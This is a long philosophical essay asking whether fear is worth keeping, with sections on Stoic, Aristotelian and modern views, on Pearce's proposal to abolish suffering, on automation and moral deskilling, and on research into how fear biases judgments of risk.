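The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, wanted people to get rid of fear altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

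1. To fear something is to judge that it is coming and that it will be bad for you.
2. Only a failing in your own character can be bad for you. Illness, poverty, death and bereavement are outside your control and cannot make your life go badly.
3. So the fear of illness, poverty, death or bereavement is a false judgment.
4. Your character is within your control, so you can avoid its failings without dreading them.

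The Stoics still expected a wise person to leave a burning house. They thought health and safety worth choosing, other things being equal, but not worth being upset about. The wise person has caution, a calm and well-reasoned avoidance, in place of fear. The Stoics also allowed for reactions that nobody can prevent. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius describes a Stoic philosopher who turned pale in a storm at sea and explained afterwards that a wise man may go pale before he has had time to think, but will not then agree that something terrible is happening. By this standard, the fire officer's racing heart is not fear until she accepts that losing her crew would be terrible.

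Most people would say that a child's death would be bad for the parents. The Stoic Epictetus advised parents to remind themselves, as they kissed a child, that they were kissing a mortal, so that the child's death would not distress them. That advice makes sense only if the death is not bad for the parents, as step 2 claims. Someone who rejects step 2 can still accept step 1 and conclude that some fears are true.

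### Courage and dependence

Aristotle thought a person can fear too little. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the courageous person fears the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time. Aristotle says that someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be mad or insensitive to pain. S.M., the patient who tried to touch a tarantula, was not brave by this standard, although the psychologists who interviewed her thought her heroic. Aristotle adds that the prospect of death pains a brave and happy man more than it pains others, because he has more to lose, whereas a Stoic sage would deny that he was losing anything that mattered.

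If courage is worth having for its own sake and requires people to fear the danger they face, then fear belongs in a good life, but only because the world is dangerous. Nobody would withhold a cure for cancer so that patients could keep facing the disease bravely. Aristotle's account implies that people have reason to fear dangers in the right way while those dangers last, but no reason to miss the fear once the danger has gone.

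Martha Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) accepts the Stoics' account of what an emotion is but rejects their account of what is bad. Nussbaum begins with her mother's death. She was lecturing in Dublin when she learned that her mother was gravely ill in Philadelphia, and she flew home too late. On her theory, to be afraid on such a journey is to judge that someone central to your life is in danger and that you cannot make her safe. That judgment may be true. The traveller could lose the fear only by caring less about her mother or by deceiving herself about the danger, and Nussbaum thinks either would be a loss. Through their emotions, people acknowledge how much they depend on things they don't control.

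This seems the best philosophical argument for fear, but it may prove less than it appears to. A judgment can be true without being worth dwelling on for a seven-hour flight. Many people in the traveller's position would take a pill that let them sleep until landing, but far fewer would take one that left them awake and indifferent to whether their mother lived. This suggests that people value the concern and put up with the fear that comes with it. In *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018), Nussbaum herself describes fear as a primitive and self-absorbed emotion that damages democracies by making citizens think only of their own safety. Her two books are consistent if the fear worth defending is mainly fear for other people.

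### Strawson and ordinary relationships

The philosopher P. F. Strawson defended a different group of emotions, which he called reactive attitudes, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). These are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another, and they include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it only if you think it was contempt.

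Strawson called the alternative the objective attitude, which means regarding a person as something to manage, treat or train. According to The Open University's teaching material on Strawson, this attitude is appropriate towards people who are not fully responsible for what they do, such as a child or an addict. Strawson says you can fight or even negotiate with someone you regard this way, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. If everyone took this attitude towards everyone else all the time, there would be no friendships or marriages of the kind people now have. In The Open University's summary, the reactive attitudes are a necessary part of anything recognisable as a person's life.

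Philosophers disagree about what makes attitudes such as resentment necessary. According to Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some readers take Strawson to mean that people are psychologically incapable of giving up these attitudes entirely. Others take him to mean that nobody can judge the whole practice of holding them using ideas that the practice itself supplies. Hieronymi thinks neither reading prepares anyone for what Strawson's essay says. A later remark by Strawson, which McKenna and Russell quote in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, seems closer to the psychological reading. He says that people are naturally committed to living together, and that this commits them to the whole web of personal feelings.

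None of this extends easily to fear. Strawson says in the original essay that the objective attitude can include fear, along with repulsion and pity. You can be afraid of a man in a violent delirium without holding anything against him, just as you can be afraid of a flood. So people in a society could give up every reactive attitude, including resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, and still feel fear, or they could lose fear and keep those attitudes.

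The argument might extend to fear for other people. A man whose wife felt no fear while surgeons operated on him might doubt that she loved him, and be hurt. He could then reasonably want her to fear for him, as he might want her gratitude, but he has no such interest in whether she fears spiders.

### Pearce's proposal

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering, including fear, in all sentient life. A page on his website, HedWeb, quotes him listing fear with sadness, disgust and anger among the "nastier primal emotions", which exist because they once helped genes spread.

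In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on HedWeb, David Pearce favours editing genes to raise the whole range of feeling, so that people still feel better or worse as things go well or badly but never feel bad. He prefers this to uniform bliss from electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, which he says would stop people responding to their surroundings. He claims that the information in feelings depends on the differences between them, not on where they fall on the scale. In a conversation with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), he imagines replacing today's range of −10 to +10 with one of +70 to +100.

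A little arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose a new feeling *h′* replaces each old feeling *h* according to the formula

*h′* = 85 + 1.5*h*.

The worst old feeling, −10, becomes 70, and the best, +10, becomes 100. Suppose a climber can follow a safe path worth +7 to her or a ridge with a 90 per cent chance of +10 and a 10 per cent chance of −10. She chooses the ridge because it averages +8. On the new scale she still chooses it, because it averages 97 and the path is worth 95.5. Rescaling feelings with a formula of this kind never changes which option has the highest average. Someone who decided by averages would therefore act as before but never feel anything unpleasant.

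Human beings may not work like that. In *Serious Stories*, on the website Read the Sequences, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the brain has separate circuits for positive and negative feedback. Fear also interrupts what people are doing and prepares them to run, and a drop from 100 to 70 might not do that. Pearce replies that some people are exceptionally happy by temperament and still respond well to events. That is encouraging, but fear presumably still makes these people jump out of the way of a bus.

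Pearce's proposal would certainly abolish the unpleasantness of fear, but it might not abolish fear itself. HedWeb describes keeping "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety and guilt without the unpleasant feelings. If fear is the emotion that presents something as a danger, then a state that does this, grabs attention and makes people flee could count as a pleasanter kind of fear.

The hardest case for Pearce is a father whose daughter is missing. In Pearce's world, the father searches as urgently as any father would, while feeling better than anyone alive today has ever felt. Nussbaum could object that such a feeling does not acknowledge what he stands to lose. Pearce could answer that the father feels the loss as a steep drop from his usual mood, and that people have only ever needed such a drop. This answer works only if a feeling can fit a bad situation by being much worse than usual,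 without being bad in itself. People today have never felt much worse than usual without feeling bad, so their intuitions about this father are probably unreliable.

Two other objections are weaker. One is that nobody can enjoy happiness without having known misery. Pearce tells Raal that it would be absurd to deny that someone in lifelong pain is suffering because she has nothing to compare it with, and the same should hold for happiness. The other is that suffering builds character. Pearce replies that long periods of low mood make people helpless, while good mood strengthens motivation. He is probably right about depression, but his reply doesn't cover a fright that lasts ten minutes.

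People also choose to do things that frighten them. The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated* cites the economist George Loewenstein on serious mountaineers, whose diaries record frostbite, exhaustion, hunger and fear. But the climbers also carry ropes, which make a climb less frightening without making it less of an achievement in their eyes. That suggests most of them want to reach the summit, or to know that they can master themselves, more than they want to be afraid.

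Pearce thinks we are biased towards the status quo, and to show this he asks whether we would urge a blissful alien civilisation to bring back suffering. Hardly anyone would, but we could still think the aliens lack something, just as we can think a friend has missed out by never having children and still not urge her to have one.

### Jo Cameron

The case of Jo Cameron, who feels little pain, anxiety or fear, is the nearest thing to a test of whether a life is better with fear in it. She came to researchers' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is usually very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. The enzyme FAAH breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron lacks a short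 stretch of DNA close to the gene for FAAH and has a common variant that weakens the enzyme itself. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people.

At 70 she scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on another for depression. Habib and colleagues found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She told them she never panics, even in danger, and gave a recent road accident as an example. She lives with her husband and has a son and a daughter.

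She also misses injuries. She has cut and burned herself many times, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. She broke her wrist without feeling pain. Arthritis destroyed one of her hips, which surgeons replaced when she was 65, but she said it had never hurt. She has long had memory lapses too, forgetting words mid-sentence and where she has put her keys. Pearce (2026), who calls her the "proof of concept" for his project, therefore overstates his case when he says that she is not impaired by any functional or behavioural measure.

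Her case does support part of what Pearce says. She seems to enjoy her life a great deal without having needed much misery for comparison, and her marriage and family are evidence against treating fear as part of Strawson's framework. But she is not an example of what Pearce proposes, which is to replace the unpleasant signal with a pleasant one that carries the same information. In Cameron nothing has replaced it, so she gets no signal when she is burned.

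Her case is also weak evidence about fear by itself. Most of the harm that Habib and colleagues record came from missing pain, so it is hard to know how much missing fear has harmed her. The anxiety questionnaire covers recent worry and nervousness, and cannot show whether she has been afraid for her children. There is also a selection problem, because she was found through a hand operation at 66, and anyone whom the condition killed young would not have been found that way. Habib and colleagues expect that other people have the condition without knowing it. Pearce himself wants scientists to study people like her for "non-obvious pitfalls", as he says in an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025).

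*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the same stretch of DNA from human cells in the laboratory cut the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. Companies have spent 20 years developing drugs that block the enzyme this gene encodes. As of 2023, none was in clinical use, and one had killed someone in a trial, apparently by acting on other targets. A pill that would give a fire officer Cameron's temperament is therefore still hypothetical.

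### Whether value is fragile

Someone who can't say what fear is good for might still hesitate to remove it, in case it matters in a way nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky gives a well-known argument for this caution in *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail.

He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. This mind works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys the sense of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A third values discoveries but not experience, so it goes on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

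Yudkowsky thinks that some components of a future's worth behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. Losing one of ten equal terms would reduce a sum by a tenth, but a single zero factor makes the whole product zero.

The examples are persuasive, but they don't show that fear is one of those factors. Yudkowsky himself says that only some losses would destroy everything. His examples in the essay are boredom, contact with reality and consciousness, and in *Serious Stories* he ranks both sympathy and boredom as indispensable. A future full of people who love each other, explore and get bored but are never afraid does not look empty in the way the endless replay does.

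Yudkowsky is undecided when he discusses Pearce's proposal directly. He guesses that an urge to avoid certain things could replace pain without hurting. Still, he is drawn to what he calls the path of courage, which would remove the kinds of pain that break people but keep the pain of broken legs and broken hearts. He then wonders whether he prefers this path only because he is afraid of a bigger change. He ends by saying he doesn't know whether people should throw away their fears.

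His more general worry is that people might remove so many large parts of human nature that the rest collapses into something simpler. That is a good reason to make such changes slowly and reversibly, but a weak reason to require that whoever or whatever makes a decision feel fear. *Value is Fragile* is about which goals shape the future, and a fire service's system could give the child's life its full weight without being afraid.

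### Losing the occasions for courage

Fear could lose its place in people's lives even if no one alters human genes. If machines make the hard choices, people may have fewer chances to learn courage, concern and remorse. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this danger moral deskilling in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). The term "deskilling" comes from studies of factories, where new machines took over the skilled part of a craftsman's job and left him to tend the controls.

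Vallor's argument builds on Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things. People develop moral skill through practice, in situations where something is at stake and they find out how their choices turned out. Automation can remove that practice, so experienced people lose their skill and beginners never learn. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, because people could also design technology to strengthen moral skill.

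If the fire service's system gave every order for ten years, the officer would never have to send anyone up a staircase while afraid for them, or face a family after getting it wrong. If the system then failed one night, she would have to do something frightening that she had never practised. She would also never have felt a certain kind of remorse. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels something that a bystander does not, because he was driving. An officer who watched a machine give the fatal order would feel only the sorrow of a bystander.

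In *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum worry that calculation is increasingly replacing judgment, which they think draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning. People may come to treat what is right as just the correct result of a calculation. That would be worse than being out of practice at judgment. Someone who knows she is out of practice can ask for help, but she won't think to if she no longer sees a moral question.

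Recent evidence suggests that practical skills can fade in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else that changed in those months may explain the drop.

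An experiment by Köbis and colleagues, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), bears more directly on morality. Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal for it between accuracy and profit. The experiment measured the effect of delegating only while people were doing it, and they might have been just as honest as before the next day without the machine. Neither study measured courage, concern or remorse over time, so the argument for moral deskilling still rests on analogy, though the analogy is reasonable.

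The usual reply is that delegation gives people more time for relationships, where emotion matters more. In *Deep Medicine* (2019), the cardiologist Eric Topol argues that doctors who hand over routine work to AI could spend the time listening to their patients. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) offers some support. It studied 263 American clinicians who let AI write up their consultations. After 30 days, burnout had fallen from about 52 to 39 per cent, and the clinicians said they could give patients more of their attention. The study had no comparison group. More importantly, the software took over typing, which does not teach courage. If it had decided which patients to stop treating, the doctors would have had more time to comfort families but could no longer have explained the decision as their own.

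In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Vallor argues that looking after someone teaches people empathy and how to depend on each other, which gives them a reason not to hand all of it to robots. But she also thinks that exhausted carers stop learning from the work, and that some help from machines could keep them able to care. The same may be true of hard choices. An officer might grow from making one a month but become numb if they had to make five a night.

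If the system is more accurate, letting the officer decide so that she can learn courage also puts the child at extra risk. Hospitals do something similar when they let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, and they justify it by future patients' need for experienced surgeons. That justification applies to fire officers only if people will still have to take over when the system fails. A fire service could reduce the risk by having officers reach their own decision before they see the system's order, and then follow the order. They would get some practice in judgment, but an officer who knows that her decision won't be carried out has much less to be afraid of.

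## The case that emotion is a bias, and the defence of fear

A fire service has less reason to let its officers practise frightening decisions if fear makes those decisions worse. Psychologists have found several ways it might. Most of their evidence comes from people answering questions about risks they would never face, so it may not apply fully to an officer at a real fire.

### The affect heuristic

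Something can be both dangerous and useful, like chemotherapy, or neither, like a lucky charm. Yet people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues proposed that a single feeling produces both judgments. Someone with a bad feeling about nuclear power would judge it to be dangerous and also to do little good.

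They tested this in two experiments. In the first, they gave some students less time to think, which should make them rely more on feeling. The hurried students' ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed than those of students who could take their time. In the second, they gave people information about either risks or benefits, but not both. People who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing new about them. That could be an ordinary inference, since a reader might assume that engineers take more care over something so useful, but the effect of hurrying is harder to explain that way.

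The officer at the burning house also has to answer two separate questions, whether the staircase will hold and whether the neighbour is right that a child is upstairs. If her dread of the staircase makes her think a collapse more likely and also makes her doubt the neighbour, she has counted one feeling twice, both times against the rescue. A system that estimated the two probabilities from separate evidence would not do this.

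A feeling can also affect a decision without changing the estimate of the risk. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their judgement of it, and that what they feel when they choose often determines the choice. People who judge flying safe but still fear it may drive instead.

### Neglect of probability

Fear depends much more on how bad an outcome would be than on how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a painful electric shock. Their bodies reacted more when the experimenters announced a stronger shock, but the probability of getting one made no difference.

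In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) measured this in dollars. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless shock, and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The table gives the median answers, along with what people would have paid to avoid a 1 per cent chance if that amount had been in proportion to what they would pay to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

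| Imagined outcome | Price to avoid a 99% chance | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Proportional price for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $10 | $7 | $0.10 |
| Losing $20 | $18 | $1 | $0.18 |

A 99 per cent chance of a shock is 99 times as large as a 1 per cent chance, so if avoiding the larger chance is worth $10, avoiding the smaller one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered $7, roughly 70 times that. People also offered too much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, but only by a factor of five or six. Ordinary caution might reasonably lead someone to pay somewhat more than the proportional price, but it doesn't explain a factor of 70.

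The contrast may be due as much to arithmetic as to fear. People can easily work out 1 per cent of $20, but a shock has no obvious price to multiply. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue in *Valuing Money and Things* that people find it hard to combine a probability with any outcome that is not already a number. Each person in the shock experiment also saw only one probability, so nobody could notice that $7 and $10 were oddly close.

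A better test keeps the outcome the same and changes only how vividly people imagine it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report such a test, which asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, the average rose from $59 for a risk of one in a million to $241 for a risk of one in 100,000. When it described a gruesome death from cancer, the average rose only from $211 to $250. The groups were small, and an earlier version with 83 students in Chicago gave a weaker result in the same direction, which could have been chance. Even the students who read the plain description would pay only about four times as much to remove ten times the risk, so strong emotion is not the only reason people neglect probability.

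Sunstein and Zeckhauser also cite a finding that people will pay more to insure a flight against terrorism than against all causes, although the all-causes policy covers terrorism too. This is a particularly clear mistake because even unusual values wouldn't justify paying more for less coverage. People probably make it because the word "terrorism" brings a picture to mind and "all causes" doesn't.

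### Road deaths after September 2001

Misjudging one risk can push people towards a larger one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risks" for unlikely events that kill many people at once. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and estimated that 353 additional people had died. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the comparison to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

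About 42,000 people died on American roads in a typical year. The estimated 1,500 extra deaths are less than 4 per cent of that total, so a small change in the expected number of deaths would change the estimate a lot. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for trends, weather and other factors, and attributed as many as 2,300 driving deaths to the attacks.

Other researchers dispute the cause. Sivak and Flannagan (2004) found the largest increase in deaths on local roads, which few people would use in place of a flight. Su and colleagues (2009) found no unusual rise in driving across the country, but they did find more deaths and more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the Northeast, near the attacks. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. In reply, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) compared individual states and found that deaths had risen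 most where driving had risen most. The rise in driving depended more on how many highways and cars a state had than on how close it was to New York.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser raise the possibility that some travellers also chose to drive because of the new security checks. The attacks probably did lead to extra road deaths, and some of those who died were probably avoiding planes out of fear. But other drivers may have crashed because they were drinking to cope with the news, and those crashes would not have come from misjudging the safety of flying.

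### Empathy for one child

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar case against empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on a few people and leaves out everyone else. People empathise more easily with those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves, and they cannot feel a thousand times worse for a thousand victims than for one. Bloom would rather people relied on compassion, a calmer concern for others' welfare, and on reasoning about how to help.

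He cites an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1995) in which participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to make her remaining life more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed the treatment more. A third of the participants asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

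Nobody heard an interview with the children she would displace, so the experiment cannot show what people would do if they empathised with everyone on the list. In practice, though, people usually hear from one side first. The judges who seem to have favoured a remorseful general also never met his army's victims.

Heidi Maibom, in *The danger of ethics without empathy*, rejects Bloom's conclusion. She thinks the main question is whether anyone can truly understand what matters to other people without empathising with them. If they can't, a hospital needs people with empathy to decide what counts as suffering and how much weight to give each kind. It could still rank the children by a rule those people wrote, without letting anyone who had just met Sheri change her place on the list.

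### Overruling fear

Sunstein thinks that governments should respond to people's considered values, not their mistakes. Elected politicians have strong incentives to act on excessive fear, so he wants specialists with some independence to check whether a proposed rule deals with a serious risk. Their main tool would be cost-benefit analysis. If a filter removed a one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer for each of 10 million people, it would prevent about ten deaths. If the government values preventing one death at $10 million, the filter is worth buying for less than $100 million. A more gruesome description of the cancer would not change the calculation, although a more painful cancer might.

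Sunstein thinks governments should take fear into account, because frightened people suffer and may stop flying or opening their mail. If information doesn't reassure them, a cheap measure that does may be worth its cost even if it prevents almost no deaths. The analyst would then count fear as a harm to reduce, but not as evidence of danger. In later work, Sunstein also allows regulators to depart from cost-benefit analysis for the sake of welfare or fair distribution, but only in compelling cases.

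For some decisions, he would go further and use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (lecture, Blog of the APA, 2023), he describes research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on American judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The researchers built an algorithm that used the information available to the judges. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 62.7 per cent of those released were later rearrested. The estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

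The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated dangerous people as safe if the charge was minor, and safe people as dangerous if it was serious. A later study found that mugshots also influenced judges, who were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed. Neither study measured fear, though a serious charge may frighten a judge. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, compares the mistake about charges to availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. The bail research is therefore a good argument for using an algorithm to make this prediction, but weak evidence that the algorithm does better because it feels no fear.

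### What an algorithm leaves in place

An algorithm of this kind always gives the same answer to the same facts, and a mugshot cannot influence it unless someone includes one in the data. But Sunstein concedes in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that designers could build an algorithm that reproduces human biases. They could do so by accident. If frightened residents call the police more often about Black men than about white men who behave the same way, the police will arrest more Black men. A system that predicts arrests will then rate Black men as more dangerous, even if it predicts arrests perfectly.

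Sunstein wrote that he knew of no proof that bail judges discriminate by race. Big Think cites a study that found bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants, and that inexperienced and part-time judges were more biased. A system trained on what defendants later did, rather than on those judges' decisions, might avoid the judges' bias if the records were fair.

An algorithm's goal can also introduce bias, even when no frightened or hostile person handles the case. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They calculated that correcting this would raise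 the Black share of the patients chosen from about 18 to 47 per cent.

Public fear can also affect an algorithm through its settings. Kleinberg's algorithm can be set to reduce crime or to reduce the number of prisoners, and someone has to choose between them. If legislators make that choice a week after a notorious murder, their fear will help determine what happens to every defendant until they revise the setting, whereas a frightened judge affects only her own cases. But citizens can see and argue about a published threshold more easily than a judge's state of mind.

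### What a death count leaves out

The philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks that experts often dismiss moral objections as irrational. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that emotions such as fear and sympathy help people notice features of a risk that a count of expected deaths omits.

Imagine two chemical plants. The first kills one of its workers each year on average, and the workers know this and accept extra pay for it. Each year the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion that would kill all 1,000 people in a nearby village. The villagers never agreed to the plant and get nothing from it. Its expected number of deaths per year is

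0.001 × 1,000 = 1,

the same as for the first plant. Most people would find the second more frightening. On Roeser's view, their fear can be a response to the villagers' lack of consent, to the unfairness of making them carry the risk for someone else's profit, and to the fact that a whole community could disappear at once.

Sunstein accepts that people care about such things and that governments should too. But he thinks neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between the public and experts. He cites experiments on nuclear waste, which people tend to blame on someone else, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. At the same level of risk, nuclear waste alarmed people far more than radon did. Roeser could explain that by the lack of consent. She would find it harder to explain why people responded to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was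 one in 100,000 or one in a million, since imposing a risk without consent is surely worse if the risk is ten times as great.

The more serious objection is that people can ask whether the villagers agreed without feeling afraid. Once consent and fairness are on a regulator's list, she can check them calmly. She would probably do so more reliably than a frightened person, because people fear sharks even though they choose to swim, and rarely fear the traffic fumes that others make them breathe. Roeser herself says that emotions can mislead and that people should reflect on them.

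Her best reply is that this list, like a list of legal exceptions, will never be complete. Regulators may leave out a consideration until frightened people protest, and may not foresee the next one. This is a good reason to consult the people who would bear a risk before writing the rules, but a weaker reason to let their fear decide each case or to require that whoever applies the rules feel fear.

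### Learning from an imagined loss

Hans Jonas thought people have a duty to make themselves afraid for future generations, and that they would learn from doing so. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that people recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, and often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. He called this the heuristics of fear. For example, few people would list walking home unobserved among the things they care about, but they may realise how much it matters to them if they imagine a city where cameras identify every pedestrian and an employer can buy the records.

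People can learn from this kind of fear what they are attached to, but not whether it deserves protection. Many white Americans in the 1950s were afraid that Black families would move into their neighbourhoods. If they had examined that fear honestly, they could have learned that they valued segregation, but they would still have been wrong to value it. To judge whether something deserves protection, people need to ask who would suffer from the change they fear and whether anyone has a right to prevent it.

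Jonas also held that, when a technology might destroy humanity, people should give more weight to the pessimistic forecast than to the optimistic one. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein replies to precautionary rules of this kind by pointing out that every option often carries frightening risks, so a rule against taking them can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that closes its nuclear plants for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal and make climate change worse. Jonas's rule works only where one option has a much worse possible outcome than the others.

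### When simple rules win

Gigerenzer, who counted the road deaths, is also one of the best-known defenders of gut feelings. He argues in *Gut Feelings* (2007) that when people don't know the odds, which he calls uncertainty, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can do better than a complex calculation.

Dividing savings equally among the available investments is one such rule. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared it with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of data, and none of the 14 did consistently better. Statisticians explain results like this by dividing the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

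expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when a method's answers are averaged over many samples. Variance is how much those answers change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the data that no method could predict. A complex method can fit more patterns, which reduces its bias, but with little data it also fits chance patterns, which increases its variance. Dividing money equally among investments uses no past data, so its variance is zero, and this can outweigh its larger bias. For 25 investments, the standard method of calculating the best mixture would need about 250 years of data to do better than equal division.

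Gut feelings can also draw on long experience. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon after. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant believed he had a sixth sense, but Klein thought he had recognised that the fire did not match the pattern he knew.

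A machine can divide money equally without feeling anything, so the success of that rule is weak evidence for the value of emotion. The lieutenant's unease is better evidence. But Gigerenzer thinks that many Americans who avoided planes in 2001 were also following a gut rule, to avoid situations where many people could die at once. He says that a rule is good only if it suits the environment, and a person with a strong gut feeling may be unable to tell whether it does. Fear after a loss, for example, helped people in the card game but cost them money in the coin game.

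In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. An experienced officer may meet those conditions for kitchen fires, but is less likely to meet them when deciding whether to risk two firefighters for a child who may not be there, because few officers make that decision often enough to learn from the results.

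Sunstein concedes that when nobody can assign probabilities, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. At the burning house, the worst outcome of sending the crew in is that the child and two firefighters die, and the worst outcome of holding them back is that only the child dies. Under maximin, the officer should hold them back however solid the staircase looks, and she should do the same at almost every fire. Following the rule means ignoring probability even more completely than a frightened person does, so she should use it only if she has no idea of the odds.

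### Fear as a question

In *Emotions are dangerous, they can't be proven wrong*, the philosopher Michael Brady (2026) objects to the popular advice that people should always trust their feelings. Emotions contain judgments, he says, and judgments can be mistaken, as when someone is terrified of buttons or a jealous person accuses an innocent partner. If every feeling counts as valid, nobody can correct anyone else. Brady thinks an emotion should prompt an inquiry but not settle it. A villager's fear of a chemical plant is then a good reason to ask how likely an explosion is and whether the villagers agreed to the risk, but the decision about the plant should depend on the answers.

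This seems the best general policy, but it has two limits. The lieutenant in the kitchen had no time for an inquiry, and his crew might have died if he had started one. Fear can also bias the inquiry. Sunstein describes an experiment by W. Kip Viscusi in which industry and government gave people conflicting reports about a danger. People gave more weight to the more alarming report, whichever side it came from. A frightened person may therefore need someone calmer to help answer the question her fear raised.

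The argument over AI in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to reach an answer. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, called the warning that AI might soon kill everyone vague and unfalsifiable, and recalled the worry over the Year-2000 bug in software that stored years as two digits. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, listed earlier predictions of doom, including a prominent scholar's 1979 claim that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war.

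Lemire is right that fearing something is not evidence that it will happen. But the Year-2000 bug is a poor example of needless fear, because programmers spent years repairing the software before the date arrived. Mueller's list is a reason to be sceptical of confident predictions, but people can only look back on predictions of human extinction that failed.

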